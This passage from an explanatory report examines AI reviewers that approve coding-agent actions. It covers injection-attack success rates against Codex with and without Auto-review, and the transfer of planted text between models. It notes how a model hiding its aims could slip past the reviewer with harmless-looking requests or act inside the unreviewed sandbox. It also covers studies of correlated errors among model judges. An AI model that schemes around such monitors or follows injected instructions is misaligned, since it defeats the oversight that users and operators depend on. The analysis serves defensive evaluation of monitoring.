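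OpenAI's own tests suggest that the reviewer usually withstands this exposure. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in synthetic cases, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injected attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It refused 90.2% of injected attempts when deletions and data tampering were included, although the researchers often agreed that the extra misses weren't serious. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved.

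Trajectory Labs also tested Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without permission checks (about 137 of 720 attempts) and 5.83% with Auto-review (about 42 of 720), a reduction of about 69%. This test is more informative about a grader than the one on Claude, because enough attacks succeeded without the grader to measure its effect. Auto-review may have wrongly approved the remaining attacks, or they may never have reached it.

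Anthropic commissioned this test of a competitor's product, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards. The researchers used their own browser tools, so the test did not involve the safeguards in OpenAI's browser extension.

The attackers optimised their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model, yet the attacks worked far more often on OpenAI's model than on newer Claude models. Planted text written for one company's model can evidently steer another's, so a firm that picks a grader from a different developer still has to keep the planted text away from the grader.

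Trębacz and colleagues don't recommend Auto-review as protection against scheming. A model that hides its aims could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed. Auto mode has a similar gap for edits inside the project.

### How much a different model adds

In both products, the grader normally comes from the same company as the agent. Steering applied only to the agent's weights or activations would not affect a grader from another company. How well that grader caught the agent's ordinary mistakes would depend on how often the two models make the same ones. Wang's comparison of self-audit with cross-audit was too small to settle this, but other researchers have directly measured how much models' mistakes overlap.

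*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models that both missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard with 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. After accounting for accuracy, sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and about 7 on a larger one. Most of the overlap would therefore remain if a firm switched to another developer's model.

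This overlap affects grading because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that all nine judges tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate than the smaller Qwen model, at 51% against 41%. The findings are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

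Newer models overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. They measured the average correlation ρ between the models' errors, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the models always err together. A panel of n graders then carries about as much information as

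n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. The table shows results on 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Three leading models from three companies were together equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent graders. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their accuracy fell to 71% and their error correlation was 0.60. Models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company, so using a different developer's model added little independence by itself.

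Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was never clearly better than its best single member, and on two of three datasets it was worse.

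The supplier-email firm could use two graders and block an email if either one flags it. If the graders miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the unsafe emails, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Two graders that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, they would together miss about 6%, so the second grader would catch only four in ten of the first one's misses.

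A weaker but less similar model could help more. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. If the firm paired its grader, which misses 10% of unsafe emails, with one that misses 35%, both would miss about 4.5% of them at that correlation. But the firm would also have to deal with the weaker model's false alarms. If that model is wrong about legitimate emails as often as unsafe ones, it could hold up about a third of them.
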